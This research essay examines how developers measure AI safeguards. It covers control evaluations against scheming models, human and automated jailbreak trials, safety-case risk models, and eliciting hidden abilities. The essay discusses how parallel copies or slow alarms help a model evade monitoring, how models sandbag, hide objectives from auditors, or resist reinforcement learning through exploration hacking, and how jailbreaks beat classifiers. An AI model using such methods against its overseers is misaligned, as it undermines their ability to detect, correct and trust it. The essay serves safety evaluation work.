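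The developer doesn't ban its own red-teamers, however, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. Instead, they take the time penalty, which a separate red team sets by testing how hard it is to regain access after a ban. This is sensible if a ban only delays the attackers the red team represents. But a red-teamer can then be detected several times and continue, whereas a single detection ends the game for a scheming model. Account bans therefore make jailbreaking more like the control game only to the extent that they are hard to recover from.

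### Many copies and slow alarms

The worked example also favors the defender by assuming a single model that the developer stops immediately. A company may run many copies of a model at once, and Open Philanthropy describes control evaluations partly as a way to test whether misaligned AI systems could collude against human oversight. Suppose ten copies each play the game from the example, and an alarm stops only the copy that caused it. The chance that at least one copy succeeds is 1 − (10/11)^10, or about 61%. With 22 copies it is about 88%, close to the jailbreaker's figure.

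The developer does much better if one alarm stops every copy. Suppose all ten copies try at the same moment, and the developer shuts them all down before the next round if it catches any of them. The chance of at least one success is then about 20%, counting a round with both a success and an alarm as a win for the model because the harm has already happened. This is still above 9% because the developer can't stop tries already under way.

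Independence is an especially doubtful assumption here. Copies of the same model will probably try similar things, so a safeguard that defeats one may well defeat the rest. That makes it less likely that at least one copy succeeds, but it also means a plan that works for one could work for all of them before anybody notices.

Slow responses can do as much damage even with only one copy of the model. If an alarm goes into a queue and the model makes ten more tries before anyone shuts it down, its chance of success rises from 9% to about 26%. With a delay of 100 tries, it reaches 88%. Redwood Research anticipates the same problem with human users and suggests pausing the accounts of people who have many queries waiting for review until the auditors catch up. A developer could also pause a model, but false alarms would then interrupt useful work.

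Because of that cost, developers may not always respond as fast as they are supposed to under the rules of a control evaluation. If the organisers end each run at the first alarm, they assume the developer would do the same on an ordinary working day. The developer could check this by sending test alarms through its real review process and recording how long people take to act and how often nobody does.

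## How strong human jailbreakers are, and what a failed attack shows

An attacker's chance of success on each try depends heavily on who the attacker is. Developers estimate this chance by running tests, and they often report that a certain number of people spent a certain number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. How much this result shows depends on how skilled those people were. Since 2024, several groups have measured the skill of human attackers, mostly by comparing them with software.

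### People and software as attackers

In 2024 researchers mostly tested defences with programs that try to get a forbidden answer in a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared six of these programs with experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. The attacks targeted four defences applied to the same small model, using 240 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A red-teamer could converse with the model for up to 30 minutes per request. If the attempt succeeded only in part, a second person started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A language model made the final check.

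People succeeded on more than 70% of the requests against defences for which the reported success rates of automated attacks were in single digits. On the three defences that Li and colleagues could test with both people and programs, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined. On the fourth defence, the reported attack success rate was zero, but people succeeded 70.4% of the time.

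Li and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons because the programs and the people worked under different rules. The programs could send only one message, while over 90% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The zero also came from the defence's own developers, who had used a different set-up. Some of the gap therefore reflects the rules rather than skill, and the study can't show how much. But testing with programs also put the defences in the wrong order, since the one with the perfect score did better than one of its rivals against programs and worse against people.

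The red-teamers did worse outside their own field. In a separate test, they tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to remove that knowledge. They had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues lifted the time limit and stopped the test after 240 hours in total. They still beat the combined programs by 25.6 points, but succeeded less often than against any of the four defences in the main test.

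A year later people were still ahead as a group, though not always individually. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences, also held an online prompt injection competition with over 500 participants and a top prize of $8,000. They compared the participants with an automated search program in 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

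So the crowd was much stronger than almost anyone in it. The comparison also favoured the crowd, because many people worked on each scenario separately and the program had only one run. Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have helped the program considerably.

The share of submissions that succeed is an even poorer measure of human strength, since beginners and people who resubmit the same text lower it. It can also make a defence look harmful. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter and 23.8% with one. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. More likely, different people attempted the two versions, or they put in different amounts of work.

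By July 2026 software had overtaken people on at least one test. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. It learned by playing against defenders that were training at the same time. Its training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses to finish its recent flagship models. OpenAI then tested it on scenarios from the 2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues had analysed, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

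Wallace and colleagues add that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. They also trained it less on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, which are the main concern of jailbreak red-teaming. They compare average success rates, and people would presumably have looked much stronger if the measure had been whether any contestant could break a scenario, as it was in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran.

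GPT-Red could also practise on its target before submitting an attack. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that roughly matched the human contestants when it had to write one attack without practice, and did substantially better once it could query the target.

Human attacks can go out of date quickly. When OpenAI reran the contest's human attacks on its newer model, GPT-5.6, none of them worked. GPT-Red adapted its attacks to GPT-5.6 and still succeeded, but less than 4% of the time.

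### Anthropic's trials of its classifiers

Anthropic has tested successive versions of its classifiers against paid volunteers. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports the first trial, in which 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours across two months attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were given ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to draw detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one. However, the prototype was impractical for ordinary use because it refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

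Anthropic then built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. The system held for five days, but four participants got through all eight questions in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

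Two features of the public challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have repaired weaknesses as they appeared. The grader also made some mistakes. Anthropic estimated that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26% of submissions. Most of the affected participants resubmitted, but many wrongly failed answers would be a serious problem for a red team that works for a single success.

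The newer trials use finer measures. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak has to answer all eight at that level. Detail matters because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had beaten the older classifiers on a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

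They report results for four systems. The oldest is their own version of the 2025 design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the request and the answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
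| The production system, which also uses the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. In every other test, someone found a high-risk vulnerability in less time, although the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours, only slightly less.

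The production system has the lowest rate of the four, but the counts are small. If it had been no better than the oldest system, participants would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the trials before testing the two newer systems, replacing half the questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving participants sample questions with grading rubrics. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this matters less than the classifiers. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the result is somewhat more impressive than it looks from the counts alone.

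Participants in Anthropic's programme made 569,000 attempts on the third system without finding a universal jailbreak. More worryingly, according to a footnote to the results, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

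### How long experts take

Government testers have had more success than Anthropic's volunteers. Davies, a member of UK AISI who has worked with most of the leading developers, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the success rate against frontier models is 100%, although stronger safeguards have made the attacks much harder. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, however, its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. According to UKTN (2025), a technology news site, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

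That is a large improvement, but several hours is still a short time for anyone prepared to work on a weapon for weeks. It is also far below the 1,736 hours that Anthropic's volunteers spent without finding a universal jailbreak. The two figures concern different systems, so they can't be used to convert volunteer hours into expert hours. But they suggest that a mixed group's total hours could be a badly wrong estimate of how long a determined expert would need.

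In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

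Others have nevertheless jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't necessarily contradict FAR.AI's result, which covers only the attacks it ran and the amount it was willing to spend. Its test could have missed a jailbreak that costs more or works on a narrower range of requests.

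### No success among 200 attackers

Statisticians have a shortcut for interpreting a run of failures, called the rule of three. Suppose each attacker independently has a chance p of succeeding. The chance that n attackers all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with total failure, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 200 attackers all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/200, or 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance that at least one of the 200 succeeded.

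For the 183 people who attacked Anthropic's prototype, the limit is about 1.6%. In the public challenge, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, a rate of about 0.3%. If the prototype had been exactly as easy to beat as the public version, there would still have been about a 58% chance that all 183 failed. The two results are therefore compatible with the systems being equally strong, even though headlines of "no universal jailbreak" and then "universal jailbreak found" suggest a bigger change.

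A limit of 1.5% may also be less comforting than it sounds. If each person had a 0.3% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the rate in the public challenge, a thousand similar people would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the finder could then share it. If a jailbreak can spread, how soon somebody will find it and how quickly the safeguards can respond matter more to the developer than the chance that any particular person succeeds.

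The rule also applies to hours. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one every 580 hours or so. But this assumes that every hour was equally productive, which is hard to believe because the group averaged nearly two attempts a minute, and much of that work was probably scripted or repetitive.

The calculation also applies only to attackers like those in the sample. Anthropic's participants chose to take part, wanted the prize and were willing to have the company record what they did. A larger sample of such people would lower the limit only for attackers like them, and the developer would learn nothing new about a government laboratory or a criminal group with different skills. For example, experts broke Anthropic's third system after its volunteers had failed.

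The equation also assumes that attempts are independent. If participants share ideas or all start from the same published attacks, 200 people may amount to far fewer separate attempts. The problem is worse in a control evaluation, where a red team might write one set of instructions for the untrusted model, run it on 200 tasks and fail every time. This gives an upper limit of 1.5% on that attack's success rate on similar tasks. But it tests only one red team, and for n = 1 the equation gives p = 0.95, so the result is compatible with 95% of comparable red teams succeeding.

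### Red-teaming as assurance

Some critics think red-teaming is too loosely defined to show much about safety. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argued this in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of exercises in industry and the research literature. The exercises varied in what they tested, who the attackers were and what resources they had, and what the developer did with the results. Their purpose was often vague. The authors accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre.

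Anthropic's reports are much more specific than this, giving the questions' subject, the threshold for success, the number of attempts and the rewards. But the term "universal jailbreak" is still somewhat vague. Cunningham and colleagues quote an earlier definition of it as a method that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system would arguably meet that definition, since it could be used to get answers to at least six of the eight questions. Their claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on requiring all eight. Both definitions are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the headline won't know which one applies.

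A more basic criticism would apply even if every exercise were perfectly specified. Shah and colleagues concede that stress tests are better at revealing flaws than at establishing safety. Nasr and colleagues go further, saying that an empirical test can't prove that a defence is robust, only fail to prove that it is broken.

A red team tests a particular system at a particular time, so its results can become outdated. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, even if the classifier was sound. A developer who updates that software after the test may introduce a weakness that the red team had no chance to find. Attackers also improve, so the failure of everyone who tried in January is weaker evidence of security by July, especially if someone has published a new method in between.

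### What a safety case does with a failed attack

The best reply to these criticisms is to make a weaker claim, as Clymer and colleagues do. They claim only that the safeguards delay novices enough to keep the risk low, and they measure the delay with a "safeguard evasion cost curve."

For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as an assistant without safeguards would give). The curve rises slowly if every request needs its own jailbreak. With a universal jailbreak, it stays flat for a long time while the red-teamer searches, then climbs steeply as the same method works on many requests. The developer adds time for account bans, combines the curves from all the red-teamers and extends them beyond the test period.

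The combined curve feeds into a model of how much harm novices would cause. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per week with an unguarded assistant, so that r requests take r/Q weeks. Let E(r) be the extra time that the safeguards add for those requests. The developer then assumes

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) weeks with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q weeks without them.

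A novice who gets past the safeguards makes the same progress as before, only later. To turn this into a risk, the developer also needs to know how long novices are willing to keep going. If p(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for t weeks, f(t) describes how many people would work that long, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a success, then

annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

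The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient novices. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, because some people would succeed anyway.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose an unguarded assistant gives a novice a 0.5% chance of success for each week of work, and that half of novices give up after four weeks, 30% after 12 weeks and 20% after 30 weeks. Their average chance of success is

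0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 15% = 5.8%.

Now add safeguards that a novice can beat with a universal jailbreak, which takes ten weeks to find and costs nothing to reuse. The people who give up after four weeks get nowhere. Those who last 12 weeks have two useful weeks left, and those who last 30 have 20. The average falls to

0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.3%.

If someone publishes the jailbreak, E(r) drops to almost nothing and the average goes back to 5.8%.

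The calculation also shows how the average time to a successful jailbreak can mislead by leaving out everyone who tried and failed. The person who found the high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system took 30 hours. If every novice could do the same, and the method then worked on every request, the average in the example would fall only from 5.8% to about 5.4%. But the participants as a group spent 1,736 hours on that one discovery, or more than 43 weeks of full-time work. If every novice needed that long, none of those in the example would last. Li and colleagues' averages of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes per successful jailbreak have the same limitation, and nobody in the main test could take longer than 30 minutes.

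Clymer and colleagues deal with this by treating E(r) as a random quantity that varies from person to person, so the estimate should include red-teamers who fail as well as those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, the developer has a flat line and must guess where it would eventually have turned upwards. The guess needs to be pessimistic, and the rule of three gives some idea of how pessimistic.

The safety case also allows for the safeguards to fail later. The hypothetical developer keeps a red team working for as long as the assistant is in use, and the team can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above an agreed threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. Novices partway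 through their projects began to progress faster, but in this example the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so the developer would have time to act if it noticed the jailbreak.

This answers much of the sceptics' case. The red team's results support a specific claim about how much effort an attack takes, the claim holds only while testing continues, and the developer has a plan for when it turns out to be wrong. The weak point is the rest of the risk model. Experts have to estimate how many people will attempt the harm, how patient they are and how much damage they would do, and there may be little evidence for any of these figures. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that the argument is hard to make if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave open what to do about harms that happen faster than the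 developer can respond. If a developer chose pessimistic values throughout, the model would always give alarming results and people would soon ignore it.

### Hours of effort when the adversary is a model

The evasion cost curve depends on human impatience, which a scheming model may not share. If a company runs many copies of a model, those copies could also work thousands of hours in total each day, so work that would take humans an extra ten weeks might delay the model very little.

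A developer could keep the general method but change what the curve measures. For a control evaluation, the horizontal axis might show the cumulative chance that the blue team has caught the model, and the vertical axis how much of its harmful side task the model has completed. A model willing to run a high risk of detection would be the equivalent of a patient novice. Nobody can survey scheming models about how much risk they would accept, so the developer would have to assume whatever level of caution was worst for its safeguards. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require converting human hours into model hours.

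Human hours would still be a useful record of how thoroughly the red team searched. If skilled people spend 1,000 hours looking for a way past the blue team and find nothing, the developer learns more than it would from an afternoon's search. But it can't assume that a model would also have to spend 1,000 hours, because a more capable attacker might think of a winning plan almost at once.

Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent and counted successes as each attacker used more computation. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones. The plateau reflected GPT-5.5's limits, but someone who had watched only that model might have concluded that the remaining tasks were close to secure. A human red team could reach a similar plateau against safeguards that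 a stronger model would get past, and more hours from the same people would not reveal the weakness.

Human red teams may still be useful stand-ins for a model that can't practise against its safeguards, since GPT-5.5 was only about as good as the human contestants when it couldn't practise on its target. Whether a red team's own practice makes up for a stronger model's ability depends on how capable the model is and whether it shows all of that ability in testing.

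## Getting a model to perform at its best as an adversary

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability at a task. A jailbreaker does this to get help that the model could already give without its safeguards. The developer can then put the same question to an unguarded version of the model and see how much of the substance got through. A team that plays the model needs it to be a capable saboteur. Nobody has a version of the model that is sure to sabotage as well as it can, so the team has no known best performance to compare its attacks with.

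Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, to test whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a dictionary. A capability is hidden from a developer who doesn't know which prompt brings it out. Showing that a model lacks a capability is hard because the right prompt may be one that nobody has tried.

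### What a jailbreak costs the model

A jailbroken model may answer and still answer badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Few people can judge whether a weapon recipe would work, so they used mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They made models treat these questions as forbidden, for example by training them to refuse, and then applied eight known jailbreaks. They define the tax as

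jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

A model that originally solved 90% of the problems and solves 45% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 50%. The jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model didn't refuse, so a jailbreak that often fails isn't mistaken for one that reduces the model's ability. Jailbreaks that were about equally good at getting past refusals reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The worst reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, while the best barely reduced accuracy at all. The refusal training had therefore left nearly all of the ability in place.

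Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, most of them written by experienced red-teamers who had attacked safeguards in real use. They compared each model's accuracy on five sets of science questions with and without a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible, and the strongest automated attack reduced its accuracy by only 2%. The steep losses that Cunningham and colleagues measured on the older Claude Opus 4 are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can get from a newer model. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses in a safety case.

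These figures also depended on elicitation. The researchers asked each question in ten different ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak. No single way was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks. A tester who used only one would have overestimated the tax and attributed to the safeguards a loss that a more persistent attacker could avoid.

The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least demanding. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, which has to work through a task in many steps, Zhu and colleagues found that a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. Control evaluations mostly involve multi-step tasks like these. A control red team doesn't have to disguise its requests, since the developer can give it a version of the model without safeguards, but the team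 may lose ability in another way.

### A model that plays a villain badly

Developers train models to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but a control red team asks a model to deceive people and sabotage their work. The team will notice a refusal, but if the model agrees and performs half-heartedly, the team may not realise that the model could do better. For example, the model might choose a crude form of sabotage or neglect its ordinary work.

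Researchers who need convincing bad behaviour sometimes avoid the ordinary version of a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet, one without the usual training to refuse, to generate sample conversations in which an assistant had a concealed bad trait. They don't report a comparison with the ordinary version, so their choice is only weak evidence that it would have done worse. A helpful-only model also solves just part of the problem, because a model can be willing to deceive without having practised it.

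Models told to underperform can do so clumsily. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that when a small model, Llama-3-8B, was told to do badly on multiple-choice questions, it mostly complied by favouring certain answer positions, whatever the question. Anyone who judged the danger of sandbagging from this model would have been studying an adversary that was easy to catch, and a larger model might sandbag more convincingly.

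Organisers can check whether the attack is harming the model's ordinary work by comparing that work with what the model produces when it works honestly. They can also run the model without safeguards to see whether it can complete the side task at all. But they have no similar check on how well the model hides, because hiding is only meaningful when a blue team is looking. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with sandbagging, which testers have to measure against a capability that "might be unknown".

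A scheming model would also have a reason to play the adversary badly. If its safeguards appear to stop it easily, the developer may give it more freedom. Under the definition in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), this would be sandbagging because it is strategic. Ordinary failure and refusal on safety grounds are not strategic in this sense, but they can produce the same low score.

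The error from weak elicitation can be large. Take some invented figures for the game in which a developer shuts the model down the first time it catches it. Suppose that the model, at its best, would succeed on 4% of tries and be caught on 10%. Its chance of winning is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10) ≈ 0.29, or about 29%.

Suppose that poor elicitation halves the model's chance of success on each try and doubles its chance of being caught. This gives the figures from the earlier worked example, in which the model won about 9% of the time. The developer would report a 9% risk when the real one was 29%. The same halving matters much less in a jailbreak test with 100 tries and no penalty for failure, where the attacker's chance of at least one success falls from 98% to 87%. A control evaluation is more sensitive to poor elicitation because a poorly elicited model succeeds less often on each try and gets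 fewer tries.

### Password-locked models

To test whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training capable models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full ability without using the password. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover, which researchers don't know in a control evaluation.

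They tested models mainly on writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The most effective method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. On the tasks with long answers, a single expert demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and could even unlock abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

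Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a less capable model, recovered less of the locked model's ability. The locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what it scored with the password, and adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think this result weakens a conclusion that Anthropic drew in 2024, when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

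The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This requires someone to recognise a good answer but not to write one. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability on the two coding tasks but did much worse on mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model was imitating hardly ever found a correct solution. When the locked model imitated a source of random text, it learned nothing.

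Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than those in password-locked models. A password-locked model follows a simple rule that researchers added late in its training, and such late changes can be shallow. In an experiment with very small models, those that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. The locked models also had no goal that hiding their abilities would serve. Unlocking them shows that a method can work, but a failure to do so would be a serious warning about the method.

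Developers could use the same idea to check a control red team. They could lock a skill the attack requires behind a password, give the team the model without the password, and measure how much of the skill the team recovers. This would show how well the team's methods work on a skill the model is known to have, but it wouldn't reveal the best attack the unlocked model could carry out.

### Auditing games

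The people who unlock a password-locked model know there is something to find. In an auditing game, one team prepares a model and another investigates it without knowing what the first team did. The hidden-objective experiment by Marks and colleagues was an auditing game with four teams of investigators. According to Anthropic, the model's objective was to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Anthropic later trained an open model in the same way and released it so others could practise on it.

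Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic applied the design to hidden ability in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbagging and three benign. A blue team, also of three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The sandbaggers were password-locked, so the organisers could prove that they were underperforming. Some models also had odd but harmless behaviours, to penalise a blue team that suspected everything.

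In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and measured the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It thought all three benign models were probably sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. The internal measurements had shown signs of deception in Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

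In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on one correct answer from a stronger model. Cedar improved sharply on several tests, and the team changed its mind. The team still got only two of the five right, partly because it ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues later found that a single demonstration would have fully recovered the other sandbagger's performance too.

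But an improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back. One benign model gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. The second sandbagger gained about 35 points on the test where it was underperforming, although the password raised its score by only 13. Training had apparently taught it new skills as well as recovering the ability it was hiding. This makes it harder for an investigator to tell whether a model was sandbagging. It matters less to a control red team, which wants a strong attacker regardless of where the extra ability came from.

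The researchers had also held a trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort. In 40 hours the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. If the project had stopped there, its organisers could have concluded that reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked. The same methods did worse than guessing against better sandbaggers and more confusing benign models. Two games can't give reliable detection rates, but the contrast shows how much better a defence can look when the adversary is weak.

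A larger 2026 experiment found the same sensitivity. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool raised success to over 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned it from demonstrations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues added the training against confessing because they thought it unrealistic that the original models often admitted their secret when asked.

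### Why an unwilling model can resist reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks well suited to control evaluations. A program can often check whether the side task succeeded and whether the blue team raised an alarm, so nobody has to write examples of good attacks. Its weakness is that the model produces its own training data.

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) the score for that answer. Let ∇log π(y) stand for the change to the model that would most increase the log of that probability. On average, reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction

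Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The contribution of each answer is multiplied by π(y), the chance that the model gives it in the first place. If a brilliant attack has almost no chance of appearing, it has almost no influence, however high its score would be.

Training also has to work from a limited number of attempts. If the model produces a good attack once in a million attempts, 100,000 attempts have about a 90% chance of including none. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reward those that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

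Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration y* changes the model in the direction

∇log π(y*).

Here someone else chooses the answers the model trains on, so the training signal from an answer isn't multiplied by the chance that the model would have given it. The model can't keep good answers out of the training data by refusing to produce them, but it can still resist training if what it learns doesn't carry over to new tasks.

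The first equation doesn't depend on why good answers are missing. An honest model that finds sabotage foreign may never attempt a competent version of it, and reinforcement learning will then improve it as little as it would a scheming model. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the term for the deliberate case, in which a model changes what it tries during training to influence the result. The paper's formal definition has two conditions. First, the model almost never produces the answers the developer hopes to reinforce. Second, it could produce them, as shown by its response to a similar prompt or its behavior after a small change to its internal settings, which means it is unwilling rather than incapable.

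They built models that behave this way from Qwen3-14B, an open model. A version that had only been told to underperform at a programming task recovered fully within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a version trained to underperform stayed well below its normal level for more than 500 steps. Another model usually passed about 65% of coding tests but only about 20% when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. The most strongly trained version of this model stayed at its low level despite reinforcement learning.

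Supervised fine-tuning quickly reversed the behaviour. On the coding tests, about 100 training steps brought the model back to normal, even though the demonstrations came from a smaller model. A model that was holding back on biology questions needed only ten steps. Jang and colleagues found this encouraging but expected, since they had produced the resistance through narrow training that further training could undo. They also note that a developer may not have good demonstrations of the ability it is worried about.

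The experiments show that a model can resist reinforcement learning when researchers have trained it to, but not whether a model would do so on its own. In a separate audit, Jang and colleagues found that leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they knew enough about their training. The models could already reason about such plans, but were mostly held back by a weak tendency to act on them.

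### Human ideas, prompts and training

A control red team can use its own ideas, prompts and further training, and usually needs all three. The rule against supplying the ability, as with the French dictionary, applies when a tester wants to know what a model can do alone, so a control red team doesn't have to follow it. People can test the safeguards harder by giving the model a plan it wouldn't have thought of. This can make up for a model that is bad at inventing attacks, but the model still has to carry them out.

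A team can revise a prompt in minutes, but the results of prompting are erratic. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues found that apparently irrelevant text could raise a benign model's score as much as a serious attempt at elicitation did. Cedar gained less from prompting than some of the benign models, so the blue team's best evidence was misleading. A control red team that relies on prompts alone has no good way to tell whether a disappointing attack is due to the model or to the wording of the prompt.

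GPT-Red's progress beyond the general-purpose model it started from suggests that training can produce a much stronger attacker. In *Ansh Radhakrishnan's Shortform*, Radhakrishnan writes that a control evaluation needs a "realistic and capable attack policy" and sees training methods as relevant to building one. Realism and capability can conflict, because heavy training may create a specialist whose attacks are unlike anything the original model would try. Such training can also damage skills the model needs for its ordinary work.

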